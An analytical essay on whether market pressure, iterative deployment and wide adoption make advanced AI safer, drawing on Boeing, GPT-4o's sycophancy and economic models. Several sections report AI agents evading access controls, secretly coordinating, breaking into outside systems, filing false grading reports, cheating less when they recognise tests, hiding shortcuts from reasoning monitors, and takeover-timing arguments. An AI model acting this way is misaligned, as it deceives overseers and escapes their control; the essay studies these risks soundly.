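Aviation has demanding customers, expensive lawsuits and a regulator that must approve each new aircraft, but competition still contributed to a serious safety failure. Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in 2010. Boeing responded the next year with the 737 MAX, an update of an older aircraft that it could deliver sooner than a new design. The MAX had software that could push its nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

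Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building AI far more capable than people would be fatal, use this case in *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*. They say that Boeing's management knew about the flaws and downplayed them under pressure to beat competitors on price and speed. They also cite Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Because both companies are still very large, Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we can't expect the market to remove AI developers that cut corners.

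The two cases show that a company can survive a serious safety scandal, but they don't show that cutting corners is usually profitable. Boeing delivered more airliners than Airbus in 2018 and fewer in every year from 2019 to 2025, so it lost business. The Volkswagen case better illustrates harm to outsiders, because its drivers got the performance they wanted while other people breathed the exhaust.

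The comparison with the MAX is weakest on what happens after a failure. Investigators recovered the flight recorders and identified the faulty system, and regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed it. The fix came too late to prevent the second crash, but the damage was limited to the people on board, and the industry could learn from it. An AI system that had copied itself to computers around the world would be much harder to shut down, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

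AI developers also have less to guide them before a failure. Boeing's engineers and regulators had decades of crash investigations and agreed methods of testing. A more independent certification process might have caught the 737 MAX's reliance on one sensor. An independent inspector could also stop an AI company from hiding a fault it knew about. But if nobody yet knows how to test for a dangerous tendency in a model, the inspector could miss it too.

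## What developers learn from releasing a system

Developers can find faults they don't know how to test for by letting people use the system and seeing what goes wrong. They usually give a new model to a small group first. While the group uses it for real work, the developers watch for bad behaviour and misuse, trace each problem to its cause, and repair the model or its safeguards. Then they give more people access and repeat the process. This reduces risk only if developers find each fault before it does serious harm and the repair still works on later models.

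### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, starting with a private trial. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company got wrong beforehand. Staff had worried most about political disinformation, so they limited the length of the text GPT-3 could produce. A later trial showed that the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and they came to think that large numbers of short posts might be more dangerous. They also found kinds of misuse that they hadn't predicted or had expected to be rarer, such as spam for dubious medical products. OpenAI ended its waiting list only when it was more confident that it could detect misuse.

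OpenAI made a more general argument for deployment in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The company used to expect a sudden jump from weak systems to AGI. If that were right, developers would learn little about AGI from today's models, and the best preparation would be to practise extreme caution on models that didn't yet need it. OpenAI now expects gradual improvement, with each model similar enough to the next for lessons to carry over, and so concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

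The argument depends on the size of the steps between models, and OpenAI partly concedes this. It says that lessons from earlier models are "not definitive" for later ones, especially if training methods change. It also expects that some future models may be too dangerous for general release, and it might offer those only to trusted users or release their outputs rather than the models themselves.

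In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but published only a small version because it feared malicious use. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, as MindStudio's *What Is Iterative Deployment?* recounts, and published the full model that November. In 2025 OpenAI cited its initial refusal to release the full model as an example of "outsized caution" relative to what GPT-2 could do.

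Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release. Brundage, who worked on the release, said it was entirely consistent with what OpenAI now calls iterative deployment. He seems right about the method, since OpenAI released the model in steps and watched how people used it. Whether GPT-2 needed so much caution is harder to judge. It did little harm, but OpenAI couldn't have been sure of that in February 2019.

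In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI drew a dangerous lesson from the episode. If AI is improving exponentially, he argues, a developer that waits until it observes harm will respond too late.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after use revealed a problem that tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

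OpenAI's automated tests of the update had given good results, and the small group of users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and decided to trust the users' approval. It later called this the wrong decision.

The users' approval was poor evidence because it may also have helped cause the fault. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and OpenAI thinks this weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. People often like agreeable answers, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal that it had become too agreeable.

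Restoring the old version of GPT-4o removed the faulty update but probably not the underlying tendency to flatter, because OpenAI's staff had been discussing that risk for some time before April. Concern about chatbots that feed people's delusions also continued. A later New York Times article about users whom chatbots had sent "spiraling" prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the problem. The more lasting change was to OpenAI's procedures. The company said it would test for flattery before each launch and treat bad behaviour as a reason to delay a release, even when user ratings were good.

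### Misuse in the threat reports of 2026

Developers also look for customers who use their models to commit crimes or spy on people. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's investigators look into suspicious activity, ban the accounts responsible and use what they find to improve its safeguards.

By investigating misuse of their systems, developers have seen attackers' methods change quickly. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reported that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up old methods. The next month, Anthropic described a campaign, probably run by a state, in which AI carried out much of the attack on its own. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* reported that every type of attacker the company investigated had since adopted this approach, including people working alone. AI carried out or coordinated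 most of the cyber operations in the report. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so most misuse may be less advanced.

Testing before release can't reveal everything that developers learn afterward. A test can show that a model can write malicious software, but not who will ask for it or how they will disguise the request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that attackers usually combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and may use different companies' models for different stages of an operation.

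Anthropic doesn't always catch misuse quickly. In one case, criminals used a stolen key to another organisation's AI account for about three weeks to attack further victims.

Banning accounts often doesn't stop the people behind them. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a banned influence operation, probably Russian, that came back and seemed to be using other AI models too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned before their posts attracted much attention. One group had tried to harass a Chinese dissident whom OpenAI had named as a target in its previous report.

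Someone who loses access to ChatGPT or Claude can also switch to an open-weight model and run it privately. The developer of that model can't see how people use it and can't withdraw it if something goes wrong. Iterative deployment therefore works much better for models that run only on the developer's computers.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents in which its AI agents did things that nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes some of these cases, including agents that got round access controls, spent money without permission or changed systems while looking for information. The incidents happened between January and 6 October, most of them in May or June. The four that OpenAI added that week all happened in June, but OpenAI did not find three of them until August or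 September.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) shows how the process is supposed to work. A few staff had been using an unreleased model that could work by itself for long periods. When a security barrier stopped it, the model often kept looking for a way through, whereas earlier models gave up. OpenAI's tests hadn't caught this behaviour.

OpenAI cut off access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that judges a whole sequence of actions, because each action can look harmless by itself. The company then recreated some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company rated all those they missed as low in severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious attempt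 to get round the safeguards.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July, a day after an alarm had led it to a much worse failure, which turned out to include the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the first sign of that failure to 12 May, when an agent in training left a message for other agents on an internal service, though the company had meant them to work separately. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. Their repairs cut the agents off only briefly, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and reach the internet. The alarm on 19 July came 68 days after the first message and three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported the attack.

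The investigation did find causes that OpenAI could act on. The test at the centre of the incident had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, which suggests that agents took more risks when they had no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some kinds of cheating. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explained in an essay that Forlini quotes that when a scoring program fails to detect cheating, the reward makes the agent more likely to cheat again.

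OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all training and testing. These measures may have improved detection more than prevention. The escape that led OpenAI to abandon a training run in September set off an alarm within minutes, but it still happened. On 6 October, a model that OpenAI was using to grade other models tried to submit false reports of its findings.

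The published incidents are probably a small and unrepresentative sample. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mainly on what companies have made public, and warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases. In September, after outsiders exposed another incident, OpenAI acknowledged having no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outsiders also struggle to find the causes because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, public reports usually leave out records such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

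Most of the cases Forlini describes in detail come from OpenAI's own training and testing. They show that a developer can learn a great deal without releasing a model to the public, which weakens the argument that safety requires wide release. But OpenAI had full access to its agents' records and still overlooked some incidents for months, so a developer learns little from more use unless someone examines the results.

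### What a large number of uses can prove

Public release gives a developer far more chances to see rare faults than testing does. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A test with 10,000 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week, the fault would appear about 5,000 times a week.

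The flattery in GPT-4o was common, but the tests missed it because nobody was measuring it. A larger test of the same kind would probably have missed it too.

A long record without failures can also show that a fault must be rare. Let p be the chance that any one use fails, and suppose that n independent uses have all gone well. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that would make a record this good only 5 percent likely:

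(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After a million uses without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million, and after a billion it is 3 in a billion.

With 500 million uses of ChatGPT a week, even a failure rate of 3 in a million would allow 1,500 failures a week, and 3 in a billion would allow one or two. That may be acceptable for bad advice but not for a catastrophe. A developer would need about 300 billion uses without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that the next billion carried less than a 1 percent chance of one. ChatGPT now has 1.2 billion users. If each used it once a week, reaching 300 billion uses would take nearly five years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

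The calculation also depends on several assumptions that are often false for AI:

- Each use is independent of the others. If 10,000 customers each repeat the same task 100 times, their million uses may be worth only about 10,000 independent ones. The upper bound would then be 3 in 10,000.
- Someone notices every failure. If people notice only one in a hundred, the bound is 100 times as high, or 300 in a billion after a billion uses.
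- The system stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and strictly speaking the count starts again after each one.
- Future use resembles past use. This fails if customers give a model new powers, if attackers find a new method, or if the model behaves well only until it has an opportunity to gain by doing otherwise.

### Whether knowledge comes from waiting or from use

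Economists have studied how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. Two papers reach different conclusions, largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether the technology is harmful.

In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, people learn by waiting. A new technology grows more productive faster than the old one, but it may have harmful uses that lead to a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Write μ for the probability that the technology is of the dangerous kind, and λ for the rate at which the disaster arrives if it is. As long as nothing bad happens, μ falls at the rate

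λμ(1 − μ).

Under this formula, people learn equally fast no matter how many industries use the technology, even if none do. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption.

Their numerical example starts with μ at 20 percent and an average wait of 20 years for the disaster, if there is going to be one. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is slow adoption, starting with the industries where the technology could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, while the loss from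 a short delay is small compared with the technology's large future benefits. Companies left to themselves would adopt it too quickly because of external costs.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) models a society that learns whether AI is harmful by using it. (Joshua Gans is a different economist from the Gan whose race model appears in earlier sections.) Society chooses how much AI to adopt in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Society initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and it values the second period at a fraction δ of the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this during the first period equals the share of AI adopted, so society learns nothing if it adopts no AI and finds out for certain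 if it adopts AI fully.

If society can stop using AI after bad news, full adoption in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

The first two terms are the expected result in the first period. The last is the benefit of carrying on in the second if AI turns out to be safe. The total is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, a society that can't learn from using AI should adopt it only if the probability of harm is below 25 percent. If using AI reveals whether it is harmful, the limit rises to about 39 percent. Between those limits, finding out is worth an expected loss in the first period.

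The table applies each assumption to the same example. The figures for learning by waiting assume that one period of study has a 50 percent chance of discovering harm if AI is harmful. All the figures come from maximising the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft, not from its final formulas, because some of those contain algebra errors.

| Probability that AI is harmful | Learning from use, adoption reversible | Learning from use, adoption irreversible | Learning by waiting, adoption reversible | Learning by waiting, adoption irreversible |
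|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adopt 100% now | Adopt 69% now | Adopt 100% now | Wait |
| 28% | Adopt 100% now | Adopt 42% now | Wait | Wait |
| 35% | Adopt 100% now | Adopt nothing | Wait | Wait |

If people learn about AI just by waiting, adopting it early teaches them nothing more, so they should do so only if it is worth having anyway. Early adoption has an extra benefit if they learn by using AI, but irreversibility limits how far they should go.

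Developers learn both from laboratory study and from releasing a system. Gans thinks laboratory study works well when a product behaves much the same in the laboratory as outside it, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short trial and still change people's behaviour once everybody uses it. The harm in the GPT-4o case also depended on how people responded, and the adoption was reversible because OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. The agent incidents fit neither kind of learning well. OpenAI learned about them mostly from its own use, and Gans's model doesn't include the possibility that use by a small group reveals most of what wider use would.

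If limited use is very informative, the two papers have similar practical implications. Acemoglu and Lensman say in their conclusion that early adoption might increase either risk or knowledge, and that adopting a technology in a few industries first might be a useful experiment. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate), Gans called for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

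Gans was mainly considering harms such as job losses and misinformation. In the two-period model, learning from use justifies much less risk when the damage is catastrophic. If the damage is 1,000 times the benefit instead of four times, and society can't learn from use, it should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below 0.1 percent. Learning from use raises that limit to only 0.19 percent, even if society can stop using AI after the first period. More periods in which to enjoy a safe technology would raise the limit further, but only if people survived the first period and could still switch the system off.

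## Failures that ordinary use does not reveal

Lessons from today's models help prevent a catastrophe only if they still hold for models that could cause one. A long record without failures doesn't show that they will, because it bounds the failure rate only if future use resembles past use. A more capable system might misbehave for the first time when it is able to succeed, or behave better when it recognises a test. Training can hide a fault instead of removing it. Companies also use their strongest models internally before customers get them.

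Experiments and company disclosures from 2026 at least partly support the concerns about tests, training and internal use. The idea that a system might wait to act until it can succeed still rests mainly on argument.

### Waiting until success is possible

Yudkowsky and Soares give the best-known version of that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that while AI is still unable to kill everyone, developers can observe a failure and correct it. Once AI is able to kill everyone, an attempt would succeed, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Developers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, but the methods have to work on the first AI that could. This is often called the "first critical try" argument.

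Comments on Barak's *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* (2025) quote the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that you want to make your colleague Bob dictator of your country. You first let him play dictator of your town to see if he abuses his power. You learn little from the trial, because the townspeople can still beat Bob up or refuse him the job, and he has no army with which to intimidate parliament. Similarly, an AI with no realistic chance of taking control has little to gain by trying, whatever its goals are.

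Developers could try to make an AI believe that it has a real opportunity and watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only if the AI would think the same way in the real case, and that expecting it to do so relies on an untested theory of how its mind works. They accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try in conditions they couldn't test, but say this requires a solid understanding that AI researchers lack.

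Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, thinks the line between before and after is much less sharp. He expects Bob to start as an intern, then manage a team, then perhaps run a town and a province, with real consequences at every stage. If AI systems became inclined to pursue their own goals in secret, the tendency would grow or shrink from one model to the next. Current models aren't perfect at anything, so he doubts they would hide it perfectly. There would be no warning at all only if a model cared about nothing but takeover and was content to leave the attempt to a later model.

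But behaviour can change suddenly even if capability grows gradually. One commenter imagines an AI whose chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and which will try only when the chance reaches 23 percent. Its developers would see nothing wrong for 22 days. If they could convince the AI that its chances were five points better than they were, it would try on day 18 and be somewhat more likely to fail. The developers would still be relying on luck, and they might not know what to change afterwards.

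Barak answers that there will be many AI systems from several companies, and that some might be caught even if each correctly judges whether an escape is worth trying. If 5,000 systems try and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being caught, the probability that developers catch at least one is 1 − 0.999^5000, or more than 99 percent. But copies of the same model tend to make similar decisions in similar situations, so 5,000 copies might give little more warning than one.

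Another commenter thinks that researchers will probably be able to study AI systems that hide their intentions, but that this research could easily go badly. If models become good at hiding their intentions long before they are capable of takeover, researchers will mostly catch the ones that hide them badly, and methods that work on those models may not work on the rest.

Warnings also help less when there is little time to act on them. Barak gives an example in which one model takes eight months to train and each successor takes half as long as the last, so all the successors arrive within the following eight months. He considers this unlikely, partly because better hardware takes time to build. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project agrees in the comments that progress will be fairly continuous. But he expects it to be so fast that no AI will seize its developer's data centre and get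 caught before another one succeeds.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026, METR estimated AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. This speedup leaves less time between one warning and the next, though it isn't evidence that the time will keep halving indefinitely, which would require a similar gain from each new model. Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's biology tests, which mostly show each model doing a little better than the last, would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

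The agent incidents of 2026 fit Barak's forecast fairly well. Within a year of his post, models had broken into other organisations' systems, long before any model caused a catastrophe, and OpenAI had paused training in response. However, those agents acted as soon as they had a chance. A model that was waiting for a better opportunity wouldn't appear in the records, so the incidents don't rule out such a model.

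Barak accepts that people might "explain away" a series of growing failures, and writes that humanity is "perfectly capable of blowing all its shots". He also believes that current alignment methods won't work for much more capable systems. One commenter says companies are already ignoring such warnings by patching each failure separately without fixing the underlying problem. If that continues, gradual deployment could produce plenty of warnings and still end in catastrophe.

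### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is useful only if the model would act the same way outside the test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where a model asked to search the web for hard-to-find facts worked out which test it was taking and obtained the answers.

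Anthropic has since measured how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports its safety testing, an investigator reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests using tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, as cheema reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The share was 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

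These scores don't measure whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. If awareness only changed the wording of a refusal, the test would still be informative, but if it turned a harmful action into a harmless one, the model would look safer than it is. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size, which is cheema's main criticism.

A small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), suggests that the effect can be large. It tested Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards against misuse, on a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated 34 percent of the time. The rate fell to 7 percent when peralice added one sentence telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate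 only from 57 to 53 percent. A developer that tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence included would therefore have seen it cheat about a fifth as often as it did without the sentence.

The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but another comparison supports them. Across a set of tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 percent. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an unintended flaw, and it seemed to lie and exaggerate about as much as Opus 5.5. Much of its apparent improvement may have come from recognising which opportunities were planted.

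When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the test.

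Believing that a situation is a test might also make a model behave worse, because a model that thinks nobody can get hurt may do things it would otherwise refuse. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers weren't sure how far the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, where it got into real organisations' systems. Developers therefore can't correct for test awareness by assuming that a model is somewhat more dangerous in real use than in tests.

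Public deployment helps reveal whether a model behaves differently when tested, because most real use doesn't look like a test. A developer can compare how often a fault appears in real use and in testing, and a large difference would suggest that the model recognises tests. This works for common faults such as cheating on programming tasks, but much less well for catastrophic behaviour, because customers rarely give a model the opportunity for it. The evidence so far shows that some models act differently when they recognise a test, but it falls well short of showing that any of them is concealing a plan.

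### Corrections that hide a fault

Companies that sell AI have a strong reason to fix the faults their customers notice. Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* gives a fictional account of how this could go wrong. Companies first train customer-service systems not to give false or offensive answers. Complaints fall, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Companies later assign more capable systems to make money, and the systems steal it from other people's bank accounts. The companies train them not to steal, and reports of theft fall as well.

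The company's chart of incidents would look the same whether the systems had learned not to steal or had learned to steal only when nobody would find out. The post compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean for years while hiding his use of performance-enhancing drugs.

An ordinary test may provide little evidence that training has removed a fault. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that training removed the fault or taught the model to hide it. A model without the fault passes the company's test 95 percent of the time, and one that hides it passes 90 percent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the fault is gone only from 50 to 51 percent, and ten independent passes would raise it to 63 percent. With a better test, which a model hiding the fault would pass only 20 percent of the time, a single pass would raise the probability to 83 percent.

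Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions stayed about the same (report quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*), so the penalty was probably the cause.

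This is direct evidence that training can make a fault harder to see without removing it. But the run wasn't part of any product, and taking shortcuts is a fairly minor fault. People still disagree about whether the same would happen to a dangerous tendency in a widely used model.

In a reply to Barak's post, a researcher who worked with him on a study of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, predicts that observed misbehaviour will fall towards zero as models get better at recognising tests and receive more safety training. The researcher adds that this "will seem like progress". Developers will also have commercial reasons to train against the misbehaviour they can see without fixing its cause. Kokotajlo similarly expects the kinds of misalignment that tests can detect to decrease, while other kinds may get worse unnoticed.

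Some corrections avoid this problem. Barak points out that developers can often trace bad behaviour to something specific in training, such as a reward for pleasing users or for passing a programming test. If they stop rewarding cheating, the model should cheat less, whether or not anyone is watching. Developers can also keep one way of checking a model entirely separate from its training, so that training never directly pushes the model to look good on that check.

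### Models that the public hasn't seen

Customers can't find faults in models that companies haven't released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at both companies. They said the companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Some people inside and outside the companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use, and others have questioned whether to train new ones at all.

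Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues agree. But companies certainly have strong models before they release them. Anthropic had Mythos-class models for about four months before making them generally available, and during that time most customers used weaker models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, which could lengthen such gaps.

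A model may also run with fewer safeguards inside the company than outside it. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports on a briefing by Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside AI companies haven't necessarily had much safety testing, and that companies' published tests may not reflect how those companies have used the models. He thought missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents but didn't name any of them.

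OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed that important safeguards were off when their models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. A public model's safeguards may therefore be weak evidence of how safe the same model is in-house. Anthropic says that running such tests without the usual cyber safeguards is standard practice, so these cases don't show how well the companies protect everyday internal use.

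Anthropic's search for incidents shows the value of involving outsiders. The company discovered only in August 2026, while preparing material to share with METR, that its first review had missed some transcripts. These contained a break-in from January, in addition to the three it had already reported. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In September, the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made the company less certain.

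Outside evaluators have had limited access, however. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, and on its own tests over 10 business days, to assess how well Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary. METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, using only the report itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted that review but did neither, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They expect the terms of future reviews to differ, now that Anthropic has promised some evaluators much wider access.

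More access won't solve every problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. The results were consistent with the model being roughly on the existing trend, and a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic supported this.

### Whether holding a model back makes it safer

If a company finishes a dangerous model but neither releases nor uses it, the main danger is theft. But companies usually have strong reasons to use a model they can't sell, especially for research. The model may then write code for the company's own training and monitoring systems, where a misaligned model could do more damage than it could working for most customers. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Barak, who is otherwise fairly optimistic about gradual progress,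 also considers it risky for a company without competitors to deploy its models only internally.

Withholding a model reduces the total risk if it lowers the risk of misuse by more than it raises the risk of takeover. Suppose that releasing a model would create a hazard of 0.3 percent a month from misuse and 0.4 percent from takeover. If keeping it in-house cuts the misuse hazard to 0.05 percent, the total falls unless secrecy raises the takeover hazard to at least 0.65 percent, about 1.6 times its level under release. Nobody has measured either hazard, but the comparison suggests that withholding helps most with models whose main danger is misuse, such as those that are very good at hacking or biology.

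For models whose main danger is misalignment, the case for withholding them from customers is weaker unless the company also limits its own use. The company can keep some of the benefits of outside scrutiny by giving independent evaluators access to the model and records of its actions. A few dozen specialists won't encounter as many unusual situations as millions of customers, but they can deliberately look for dangerous behaviour that customers would rarely trigger. They can also examine a model before it helps train its successor, whereas customers may not see it until months later.

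## Whether widespread use makes an AI takeover harder

An AI system that fooled its developer would still need money, computers and influence over important institutions before it could take over. Companies, governments and other AI systems could obstruct it. Widespread use of AI might give them practice and better tools for doing so, or it might give the system much of what it needs before anyone notices a problem.

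People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In a slow loss of control, people hand over work and decisions one at a time, usually for sensible reasons, until they can't take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people who delegate to a system haven't lost control of it if they can still overrule it, replace it or change its rules.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge

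Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that the use of AI lags behind improvements in it. After researchers improve a model, someone has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations may have to change how they work. The productivity gains from electricity took about 40 years to appear after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too. They cite an August 2024 study in which 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

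In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also describe a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find patients whose sepsis doctors have missed.

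Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations can limit an AI system's power, however capable it becomes. Organisations can give it only the access a task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs like those that stock exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because they think the person would end up approving everything or the company would lose to a less careful rival. They expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable.

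Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor want to spread defences across society, so that a failure at one AI company doesn't leave everyone exposed. They call this resilience, and prefer it to "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can have powerful AI. If most institutions relied on a few models, they would share those models' flaws, much as computers running Windows were infected by the same worms in the 2000s. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open model releases, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

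Narayanan and Kapoor treat arms races as a problem for the regulators of each industry. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been careful and done well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media companies faced less pressure to be safe because people found it hard to trace harm to a particular product. Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race into careless civilian adoption, since most accidents would happen at home. They note that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. The comparison with nuclear power fits an AI system that fails in a hospital better than one that copies itself to computers abroad, where the harm may not stay in the country that deployed it.

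In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could settle the matter. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it.

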